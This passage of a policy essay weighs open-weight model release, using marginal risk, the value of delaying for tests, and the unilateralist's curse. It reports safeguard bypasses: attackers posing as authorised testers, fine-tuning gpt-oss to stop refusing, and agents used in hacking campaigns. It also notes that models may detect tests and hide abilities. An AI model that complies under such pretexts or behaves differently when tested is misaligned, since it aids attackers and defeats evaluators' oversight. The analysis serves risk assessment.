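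With their own method, they filtered out medical documents, then interrupted training at regular intervals to push the weights away from predicting some of the removed documents. The resulting model needed 2.1 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone. In their smallest model the advantage was only threefold, so the method seems to work better at larger sizes. But 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the text in the original training run.

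Filtering also doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information herself. O'Brien and colleagues asked filtered models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding another safeguard made the models worse at using the abstracts, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model.

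It isn't clear how much this weakness matters. If a model can find the information with a web search, so can its user, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model then gives only limited extra help. Human experts, however, are better than novices at searching in their own field. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks this knowledge would be less useful even with a search engine, but they knew of no direct test on large models.

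Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. In the studies that Casper and colleagues reviewed, it worked for broad areas of science but not for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as producing abuse. Cybersecurity may be especially difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. If Z.ai had removed everything about breaking into computers from GLM-5.2's training data, the model would probably have been much less useful to Hugging Face after the July 2026 break-in. The *Deep Ignorance* models are also much smaller than K3, which has about 400 times as many weights.

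### What waiting is worth

If safeguards may fail and a release is permanent, a developer has a reason to find out more before releasing a model. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the general form of this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of natural land. An owner who preserves the land can still develop it later, but she can't restore it once she has developed it. If she expects to learn more about what the land is worth, waiting has an additional value because it leaves her free to act on what she learns. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

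Suppose a developer thinks its model has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. Counting the effects on everyone, publishing the weights does good worth 10 if the model is safe and harm worth 20 if it is dangerous. Releasing now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Never releasing is worth 0, so if those were the only choices, the developer should release.

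The developer could also wait and test the model. Suppose waiting reduces the gain by 1 if the model is safe, because people get the benefits later, and has no effect if it is dangerous. With a perfect test, the developer publishes a safe model for a gain of 9 and keeps a dangerous one private. The expected gain from waiting is then 0.8 × 9 = 7.2.

A more realistic test might catch only half of the dangerous models while never rejecting a safe one. This leaves a 10 per cent chance that the developer publishes a dangerous model, so waiting is worth 7.2 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2. That is less than with a perfect test but still more than 4.

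The gain from waiting comes entirely from learning. If the developer waited without testing and then published regardless, it would get 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is worse than releasing now. The quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to this result, which is 4 with the perfect test and 2 with the weaker one.

More generally, let c be the share of dangerous models that the test catches and d the loss from delay when the model is safe. Testing prevents an average loss of 4c and delay causes an average loss of 0.8d, so waiting is worthwhile if d is less than 5c. That limit is 5 for the perfect test and 2.5 for the weaker one. If d is 1, waiting is worthwhile with any test that catches more than a fifth of dangerous models.

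Suppose the developer launches the same model through a closed service. If the model proves dangerous, the developer notices and switches it off after harm of 2 instead of 20. With the same benefits as before, launching at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, which is better than even waiting for a perfect test. A developer could therefore reasonably launch a closed model today and hold back the weights. It might also learn something from the closed launch.

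The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If the chance of danger were 2 per cent instead of 20, releasing now would be worth 9.4 and waiting for a perfect test only 8.8. For an ordinary small model, months of testing would be a waste.

### When waiting is a mistake

A value of 1 for the harm from delay may be much too low, because some of that harm is also permanent. The doctoral student's funding, for example, runs out before the weights are released. So waiting closes off some options too, and Arrow and Fisher's argument favours it only if publishing would close off more important ones.

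Delay can be especially harmful to the developer. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July. If it had held back K2.5 for six months of testing, the model would have come out just as K3 was making it obsolete. Moonshot might easily have lost more than half the value of the release. Everyone else would probably have lost less, since they could have used other open models in the meantime. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to release too early.

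Testing may also reveal very little. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian parliament in February that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). The same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might not show up until after release.

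These are good reasons to doubt that a perfect test exists, but waiting can be worthwhile without one. Krueger's description fits the weaker test in the example, which catches some dangerous models but can't prove that any model is safe. The argument for waiting fails if the test catches too few dangerous models or raises too many false alarms. If the weaker test also led the developer to abandon one in six safe models, waiting would be no better than releasing now. Waiting is also not worthwhile if the developer intends to publish the model whatever the result.

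Özcan and colleagues conclude that a developer must not release a model if it can't do so safely. In the example, a model that passes the weaker test still has about an 11 per cent chance of being dangerous, yet publishing it is better than keeping it private when the possible harm is 20. If the possible harm is 200, the remaining risk outweighs the benefits. Their rule therefore seems right for potential catastrophes but too strict for smaller harms.

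A rival may publish a similar model while the developer waits. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for further safety tests, including fine-tuning it for malicious tasks. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks of the release of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

Suppose the rival's model is dangerous in the same circumstances and appears just as the developer finishes testing. The public then gets the benefits late and the harm anyway, an outcome worth 3.2 whatever the developer's test shows. Waiting is still better than releasing now unless the chance of this is above 80 per cent with the perfect test, or 60 per cent with the weaker one. A developer whose model is only slightly better than several open competitors might reasonably expect a rival to catch up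 during a six-month delay, though perhaps not in three weeks. If its model is far ahead of every other open model, a rival is less likely to catch up in time, so the developer has a stronger case for waiting.

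## What a release adds when similar models already exist

Even a permanent release can do almost no harm if anyone who wanted to misuse the model could already get the same help elsewhere. The harm depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Developers often defend a release by arguing that it adds little marginal risk, and they are often right to do so. But when many developers do this one after another, the small risks they add can accumulate into a large one.

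### Measuring marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, brought the idea into the debate about open models by adapting a method that security experts use to analyse threats. Their version has six steps. The analyst first names a threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. She then finds out how much of the harm already happens without open models, and what defences exist against it. Next, she estimates how much open models add to the harm and how easily defenders could deal with the increase. Last, she states her assumptions and how uncertain she is.

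Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image generators posed a considerable marginal risk in the case of fake sexual images of real people. People had made such images with Photoshop long before these generators existed, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 of them using older techniques. But anyone could fine-tune an open generator to depict a particular person, and once somebody shared the result, people with no skill could use it. The generators ran on a phone or a laptop, so there was no realistic way to keep people from using them, although websites could still remove versions made to produce these images.

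In February 2024, they reached the opposite conclusion about software that searches for security flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could run the same tools first, and there was no evidence that a criminal had succeeded with an open model. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't shift the balance between attackers and defenders much, so the conclusion needs to be checked again before anyone applies it to a 2026 model.

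Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of misuse with their six-step method and found that six of the studies were incomplete. A study that fails to show an added risk hasn't shown that there is none, though supporters of open release sometimes take this finding as good news. The method leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of, and it doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of publishing.

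In 2026 marginal risk is a standard part of release decisions, at least on paper. Tse and colleagues use it to decide how much testing a model needs. A model that exceeds the best closed models gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that equals them gets standard tests, and one well behind them gets a light check. They concede that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what already exists. Zhang notes that the comparison can also mislead, because people need to agree on a baseline and often can't. A model that adds no risk compared with the best closed model may still add a great deal compared with what criminals can actually use.

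### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Suppose a developer correctly expects a rival to publish an equally capable model T months after its own. The developer's release then changes only those T months, because whatever happens afterward would have happened anyway. If a public model of this kind does good worth b and harm worth h each month, the release causes T × b of good and T × h of harm.

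If a similar model would have been released anyway after a time T, the release adds only the benefits and harm that occur during T. Its net effect is T × (b − h), where b and h are the benefit and harm per unit of time. A small T therefore makes a harmful release less harmful but can't make it beneficial. A developer who says that criminals would soon have had such a model anyway should admit that hospitals would have too. The company's own gain from being first may not shrink as much. If T is two weeks, the public has little at stake, and the company's interest can easily decide whether it releases the model.

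The 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* roughly estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay takes to have killed 30 million people. The essay puts this added chance at somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year. Exactly 0.1 per cent would give 30,000 deaths a year, and 100,000 would require about 0.33 per cent, so the estimate is very rough, as the essay acknowledges.

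The essay compares this with a world in which nobody publishes such a model. If a rival would publish one six weeks later, a single developer's release would account for about 12,000 of the deaths. Most of the deaths would then have happened without that release, but the harm it adds is still enormous.

The developer doesn't know T, the time until someone else publishes a similar model. Suppose it sees an 80 per cent chance that a rival will publish in two months and a 20 per cent chance that nobody will for two years. The most likely value of T is two months, but the average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 24 = 6.4 months, and the expected harm depends on the average. A developer that plans for two months will therefore underestimate the harm by a factor of about three.

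Predictions about rivals can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and each would keep its weights private if the other did. If each expects the other to publish, both publish, and either can then correctly say that its own release made no difference, given what the other did. But if they had been able to agree to keep their weights private, it might have been a long time before anyone released a similar model.

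Finally, a release can change who publishes next, as R1 seems to have done, and its effects then last longer than the T months. This can be a reason to release, because a careless rival may see no room for its own model and give up if a careful company publishes first. But if the rival publishes anyway, little is gained, because even if ordinary users prefer the careful company's model, criminals can still use the rival's if it is more useful to them.

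### T is not the lag

T is the time until another open model would do as well if the developer held this one back. People often estimate T from the gap between open and closed models, but that gap is the time since a closed model first did as well as today's open one, and it can be very different from T.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, about four months after closed models of similar hacking ability. Kimi K3's weights came out on 27 July, so if K3 is at least as capable, T for GLM-5.2 was only about six weeks. T can be longer than the lag behind closed models. If a company trails the closed frontier by two months but leads every other open developer by a year, T is twelve months.

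The lag is a reasonable guide to T in one case, when a company at the closed frontier considers publishing its best model. If Anthropic published Fable 5's weights, the public would get a model that open developers would otherwise need several months to match, provided they keep up their recent pace.

### How far behind open models are

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. The easiest tasks suited a technically minded person with little security experience, and the hardest called for more than ten years of it. Among the open models, GLM-5.2 did about as well as two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which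 had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about twenty computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. The network had no active defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-run company. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the results on the 70 tasks because it has fewer such networks.

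The overall lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also much cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Attackers can afford many more attempts with a cheaper model, so comparing scores alone probably understates what a cheap open model adds.

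The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 the same month and found a similar lag in hacking ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) again puts the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, and level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in general ability. GLM-5.2 was well behind the newest closed models. On a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, it scored 21 per cent, against 38 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57 for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April.

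CAISI switched off the outer filters on these closed models to see what they could do at their best, which members of the public can't do. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks without stating a malicious purpose. AISI found that V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but usually complied when the testers asked again. So a criminal who can't reliably get past a closed model's safeguards gains more from an open one than the lag suggests.

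Epoch AI, a research organisation, put open models' average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months, up from its earlier measurement of three. Both figures come from an index that combines many tests, and the result depends on how the tests are combined. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, while CAISI's estimate was six months.

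Some of the disagreement may come from public tests, which developers can train for, deliberately or not. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. CAISI's results fit this. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored 91 per cent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but on CAISI's private programming test GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61. However, people who run private tests often use outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and these hosts may run open models badly.

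It isn't clear that the gap is closing. AISI's figures for hacking suggest that it is, but in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, which the company had held back for further tests, six to seven months behind. Closed models had made an unusually large jump in April with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, they would match these two between August and November 2026, although AISI warns that its results don't predict this. GLM-5.3 had probably not matched them yet.

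### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer can measure marginal risk before publishing by trying to make its own model dangerous. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this for OpenAI with the larger gpt-oss model. They simulated an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of perhaps a million dollars or more, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch.

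They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, until it almost never refused. It still did as well as before on general science questions. For biology, they then let it search the web and trained it on specialist questions and on laboratory instructions containing mistakes that another model had inserted. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

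The biology training worked quite well. The altered gpt-oss did slightly better than OpenAI's closed o3 on one of four biology tests and worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. In tests by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. The hacking training helped very little. The model still performed worse than o3, and no model completed any task on the simulated networks without hints from the testers.

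Based on this work, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even the altered model stayed below the company's "High" level of danger. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Another open model already matched or came close to gpt-oss's scores on most of the biology tests. OpenAI judged the marginal risk small and released the models.

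That judgement seems fair. The comparison with o3 supports it only weakly, because o3 was closed and a criminal would have had to get past its safeguards. The comparison with other open models is more relevant, and that test was biased against gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned their own model for harm but left DeepSeek's, Moonshot's and Alibaba's as they were, so those models' worst-case scores were probably higher than the measured ones. But they also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They acknowledge that the release may have added a little to what people can do with biology.

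### Misuse on record

Evaluations measure what a model could do for a criminal, while the evidence of actual criminal use of open models is strongest for sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents with identifiable victims, and by early 2024 people had used open models to make vast numbers of such images.

Hacking is harder to assess. In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described an attack on an Asian government, and Taiwan then confirmed that its agencies had been the target. According to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*, the attackers ran up to eight AI agents at once over four days in early July. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it carry out a long task by itself. The agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. When one method failed, another agent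 searched the internet for an alternative.

The headline of TechRadar's *World-first autonomous 'end-to-end' AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* called the operation "fully open source", which goes beyond the evidence. The software that ran the agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, was free to download, but it can work with many models, and Dream couldn't tell which one the attackers had used. The attackers got round the model's safeguards by claiming to be running an authorised security test. They wouldn't have needed this story if the model had no safeguards, so they were using either a closed model or an open one whose safeguards they hadn't removed.

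The attack also may not have been as autonomous as the headlines suggested. Taiwan's digital ministry found that the hackers had "combined conventional operations with AI agents" (*Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, 2026). The ministry also said that the agencies had successfully handled the incident (AsiaOne, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, 2026).

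Keeping a model closed doesn't prevent such attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described spies who had built a similar system around Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The system divided an attack into small technical jobs and gave them to copies of Claude, with no human directing the details.

The number of cases like these doesn't show that criminals prefer closed models. Anthropic could report on the spies using its model because it could see what they were doing. If they had run GLM-5.2 on their own machines, the public would probably have learned about it only through the kind of luck Dream had when the attackers' files turned up in an online archive. The shortage of proven cases is some evidence against a very large number of attacks with open models, but little evidence against a moderate number.

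### Twelve small steps

Suppose twelve developers publish one after another, and each release raises the existing risk by 5 per cent. Nobody would call any one of these releases reckless, but after all twelve the risk is about 1.8 times what it was at the start (1.05 to the twelfth power). Each release also adds more than the one before. If the risk starts at 100, the first release adds 5 and the twelfth adds 8.6. A rule that permits any release adding no more than 5 per cent therefore sets no limit on the total risk, and fifteen releases that each add 5 per cent would more than double it.

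A series of releases could reach a dangerous level of risk without any obvious jump, because every developer compares its model with the best one already public, and every release raises that standard for the next. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem in their own method and advise developers to look at a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether such a series has changed what they should be willing to publish.

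Measuring from a fixed baseline at the start of the series would show the total increase in risk, which is 80 per cent after the twelfth developer's release. But that developer could fairly object that it caused only about a tenth of the increase. If it had withheld its model, the risk would have been 171 instead of 180.

The objection is correct, and replaceability works the same way. If twelve developers are about to publish equivalent models within weeks of each other, each release makes little difference alone, but together they account for the whole effect. Marginal risk is therefore the right measure for a developer that can control only its own release, but the wrong one for a government writing rules for all twelve, or for the developers themselves if they could reach an agreement.

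The 5 per cent figure is invented, and real risk is unlikely to grow so evenly. Several models in a row might add nothing, and then one might make a difficult kind of attack easy. Comparing that model with the previous one would show the jump clearly, provided the developer tested for that kind of attack.

### Whether defences keep up

The calculation above assumes that nobody does anything about the risk. In practice, companies repair their software and banks learn to recognise new frauds. To cancel a 5 per cent increase from each release, better defences have to remove about 4.8 per cent of the risk before the next one. If they remove only 3 per cent, the risk after twelve releases is about 25 per cent higher, rather than 80 per cent. A good defence also works against every model already in circulation, which nobody can recall.

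How much defences can do depends on the threat. Someone who wants to make a virus may need to order DNA from a manufacturer. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* suggests that proper checks on orders and customers could remove most of the risk from amateurs, though not once models can help to invent new weapons. Defences can do little against fake sexual images, because the victim can't make herself harder to depict in advance.

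The lag between closed and open models should help, since people can see from closed models what open ones will soon be able to do. AISI calls this "preparation time". Astral Codex Ten puts the lag at about six months and expects the closed models available at the time to help people prepare.

The timing of a release can affect how much harm it adds when a rival would have published a similar model anyway, because some months are more dangerous than others. Suppose a closed model gains a new hacking ability in January and defenders need six months to repair the flaws it can find. If a developer publishes an equally capable open model in April, defenders are exposed for three months. If a rival would otherwise have published one in June, they would have been exposed for one month anyway, so the April release adds two dangerous months. Waiting until July would add none, and the release's benefits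 from then on would come without this particular harm.

So a lag can make an open release much safer, but only if defenders use the time. Four to seven months isn't long for a hospital with old computers. Defenders also need access to the closed models, and the safeguards that keep criminals out can block them too. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it turned to GLM-5.2 after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Closed developers could fix this by giving trusted defenders better access. Until they do, defenders can't make full use of the lag.

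### Releases at the frontier

A release at the frontier lacks almost everything that makes a release behind it fairly safe. People have not had months to see what a closed model with similar abilities can do, and defenders have had no warning. No open model does nearly as well, so T is at its longest. But a long T also makes the benefits larger, so if the model is good for the world, withholding it forgoes more benefit than withholding one with six close competitors.

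Many American developers publish their second-best models rather than their best. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, a more capable closed model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues against this practice because it would leave everyone dependent on a few companies. The article would permit open release by default and restrict it only when there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. It notes that model safeguards are only one layer of protection, since banks can block fraudulent payments and laboratories can refuse suspicious orders.

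Its strongest point is that even the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. Experts disagreed widely about how much AI helped attackers when the article appeared in August 2025. The claim was already doubtful for biology, where OpenAI had begun treating its new ChatGPT Agent as highly capable the month before. It is much harder to maintain for hacking after the April 2026 models, which made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded.

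Demanding confident evidence of harm also favours publication more than it should. A developer may never get such evidence before it releases a model with new abilities, and can't act on it afterwards. In the earlier example, a 20 per cent chance of serious harm justified waiting for a test, though it was not confident evidence. AI Frontiers partly addresses this problem by accepting that governments might require outside tests before a frontier release and a written justification from the developer. This would be a sensible compromise if a failed test could stop the release.

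*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* argues that the benefits of publishing the models in question probably outweigh even the estimated 100,000 deaths a year. It puts the chance that AI systems will eventually take over from humans at about 30 per cent. Open models let outside researchers study how to prevent this and make the public more aware of what AI can do. A commenter replied that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If that is still true, publishing a frontier model improves safety much less than the author hopes.

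The author would oppose releasing more capable models, such as ones that can speed up progress in AI methods by half or can copy themselves and keep running without help. Even below that level, where the benefits seem to outweigh the harms, the essay calls publication "a unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to take, unless an impartial body such as a citizens' assembly makes the decision.

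## Why the most optimistic developer tends to decide

Suppose five developers each have a model of about the same ability, and publishing any one model's weights would do somewhat more harm than good. All five want what is best for the world and study the question carefully. Four conclude, correctly, that publication would be harmful. The fifth mistakenly concludes that it would help, so it publishes, and the other four can't stop it.

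Nobody here was greedy or careless, but things went wrong because one favourable judgement was enough for action, so the four correct judgements had no effect. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In a unilateralist situation, each member of a group can carry out, or block, an act that affects everyone, whatever the other members think. If any member can carry out the act and each follows only its own estimate of the act's value, the act is too likely to happen. One of their examples is a country that cools the planet by putting sulphates into the atmosphere after nineteen other countries considered doing so and decided against it.

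### One positive estimate is enough

In their model, N agents consider the same act. The act's true value, V, is negative if the act does more harm than good, but nobody knows V. Each agent's estimate equals V plus a random error. The errors are independent and average to zero, so no agent is biased. An agent acts if her estimate is positive.

Suppose V is negative. An agent then acts by mistake if her error is greater than −V, because an error of that size lifts her estimate above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x, she avoids the mistake with probability F(−V). The group avoids the harmful act only if all N agents avoid the mistake, which has probability F(−V)^N. So the probability that somebody goes ahead is

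P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve in which about two-thirds of errors lie between −1 and 1. F(1) is then about 0.841, so a single agent goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. The probability that at least one agent goes ahead is 29 per cent with two agents, 49.9 per cent with four, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten. Bostrom and colleagues say it passes 50 per cent at four agents, which is slightly too high. The tenth agent is no worse a judge than the first, but adds another chance that someone will overestimate V by enough to go ahead.

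Agents are less likely to carry out very harmful acts. With five agents, the chance that at least one acts is 84 per cent for an act worth −0.5 but only 11 per cent for an act worth −2. Multiplying each probability by the harm gives an average loss of 0.42 for the act worth −0.5, 0.58 for an act worth −1, and 0.22 for the act worth −2, so the curse does the most damage when an act is moderately bad.

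But what counts as "moderately" harmful depends on how uncertain people are. If poor evidence makes typical errors ten times as large, an act worth −10 is as likely to happen as an act worth −1 was before, and it does ten times the harm. Nobody has much evidence about how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so even if every developer means well and the possible harm is large, some may not see the danger.

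One big advantage of letting anyone act is that beneficial actions almost always get taken. If V is +1, the probability that all five agents wrongly hold back is about one in 10,000.

### Auctions and juries

Economists had already studied a closely related problem, the winner's curse. Suppose several companies bid for the right to drill an oil field whose value none of them knows. Each estimates the value, and the company with the highest estimate outbids the rest. If the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, and the winner overpays.

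The most optimistic developer's overestimate tends to grow with the number of developers. With standard normal errors, the largest of five errors averages about 1.16, and the largest of ten about 1.54. So when the true value of publishing, V, is −1, the most optimistic of five developers estimates that value at about +0.16 on average, enough to justify publishing.

An oil company that overpays loses its own money, which gives it a reason to bid lower next time. A developer that publishes a harmful model mostly hurts other people, and it may never find out. Learning from experience therefore probably does less to correct the unilateralist's curse than it does to correct the winner's curse.

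The same estimates can produce very good decisions if the developers vote. The eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time and the voters' errors are independent. When V is −1, each developer is right 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of five is wrong only if at least three err, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the obverse of Condorcet's theorem, because a vote follows the middle estimate whereas unilateral action follows the highest.

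The five developers' judgements are equally good in every row of this table. Only the rule for combining them changes.

| Rule for five developers | Act worth −1 goes ahead | Act worth +1 fails to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One developer decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All five average their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Anyone may veto | 0.01% | 58% |

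### When anyone can block

The bottom row shows the reverse of the curse, where one mistaken agent can block a good act. If an act worth +1 needs the consent of all five agents, each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, so the chance that at least one objects is 58 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They grant that many vetoes reflect national interests, but some may come from honest misjudgement of what a resolution would do.

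Anyone who wants to prevent reckless releases should therefore be careful about adding veto points. If a developer needed approval from five independent safety bodies, and any one of them could block a release, the public would lose most of the models worth +1.

When several developers have similar models, one that withholds its model isn't exercising such a veto, because the others can still publish. The two errors therefore don't balance out. If only one developer has the capability, its choice is decisive either way, and it errs 16 per cent of the time in each direction. The curse doesn't arise in that case, though there is still the ordinary risk of relying on one judge.

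Vetoes may be common inside a company, though. If the lawyers, the safety team and the chief executive can each stop a release, the company will tend to release too little by its own standards. This could partly offset the unilateralist's curse between companies. But one release is enough to make a model available to everyone, so internal vetoes elsewhere offer little protection against a start-up where one founder decides.

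### Three ways to correct for it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Someone who acts for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act or block alone, by just enough that the curse would disappear if everybody did the same. The principle still permits acting alone, and they describe three ways to make this correction.

The most obvious remedy is for the developers to talk. If the five developers share their evidence and act on the average of their estimates, they publish a model worth −1 only 1.3 per cent of the time. This works better than a vote because an average takes account of how strongly each developer leans. But talking takes time, and the members of the group may not know who the others are. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. For example, scientists who have found out how to make HIV spread through the air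 can't consult widely about whether to publish the method without revealing it. AI developers are better placed because they can let outsiders test a model through structured access, without handing over its weights.

People may also disagree after hearing the same evidence. The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions. Real developers start from different beliefs, so his result doesn't help much in practice.

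Agents who can't talk to each other can still adjust their own estimates. An agent's decision to act matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others presumably judged the act less favourably than she did. So she should estimate its value on the assumption that her initial estimate is the highest, just as a sensible bidder estimates the value of an oil field on the assumption that everyone else bid less.

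How far each agent should raise her threshold for acting depends on which values of V are plausible before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose that V initially follows the standard normal distribution, so good and harmful acts are equally likely, and that the errors in the agents' estimates follow it too. A lone agent should then act on any positive estimate. With two agents, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. When four agents use a threshold of 1 instead of 0, the chance that an act worth −1 goes ahead falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. However, the chance that they miss an act worth +1 rises from almost zero to about 6 per cent.

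To find the right threshold, an agent has to know how many others there are, how large everyone's errors tend to be, and that the others are making the same adjustment. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually find it. A developer could still use the direction and rough size of the correction. If it has three rivals in the same position, a slightly favourable estimate isn't enough to justify release.

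Finally, agents can keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest agent decide, cuts the group's error rate from 58 per cent to 16, because the decision no longer automatically falls to the most optimistic agent. A majority vote does much better. If the members can't hold a vote, each can estimate how it would go and act only if the majority would probably be in favour. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so this won't work perfectly, but it should restrain those who know that they are unusually optimistic.

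Developers can also follow an institution that discourages acting alone. In the early 2000s, after some people thought two papers might help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen such papers and seek outside advice before publishing them. The procedure had no legal force. National law can also discourage developers from acting alone, but then the most optimistic government tends to decide instead of the most optimistic developer.

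Asilomar is the best-known case of scientists creating a new procedure for themselves. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, which might have produced dangerous microbes. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop this research until they could discuss the risks. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

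AI developers could copy the procedure but would find it harder to keep to. The microbiologists were colleagues in one country, pausing for well under a year. The leading open-weight developers are companies, most of them Chinese, whose models can be out of date within six months, so each would lose a lot by waiting while a rival went ahead. Asilomar still shows that a group can agree to wait before anyone knows how large a danger is.

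### Would rational developers fall for this?

The agents in the basic model are naive in that they draw no conclusions from the existence of other agents. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that rational agents wouldn't behave like this, and that people who cite the curse often leave this out. Bostrom and colleagues were largely aware of the point, which is why they discuss adjusting one's estimate, but it deserves more attention than it usually gets.

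The argument comes from the study of juries. Under a rule that requires unanimity to convict, a juror's vote matters only if all the other jurors vote guilty. Those votes are evidence of guilt, so a rational juror may vote guilty even though she leans towards innocence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that when all jurors reason this way, a unanimity rule may convict many innocent people, and that larger juries can make wrongful convictions more likely. Keeping a capability private is like convicting under this rule, because every developer that has the capability must agree to it.

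Suppose five agents initially think an act is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each gets a private signal, good or bad, that is right 75 per cent of the time. One gets a good signal. She knows that each of the other four would act on a good signal and stay silent only on a bad one.

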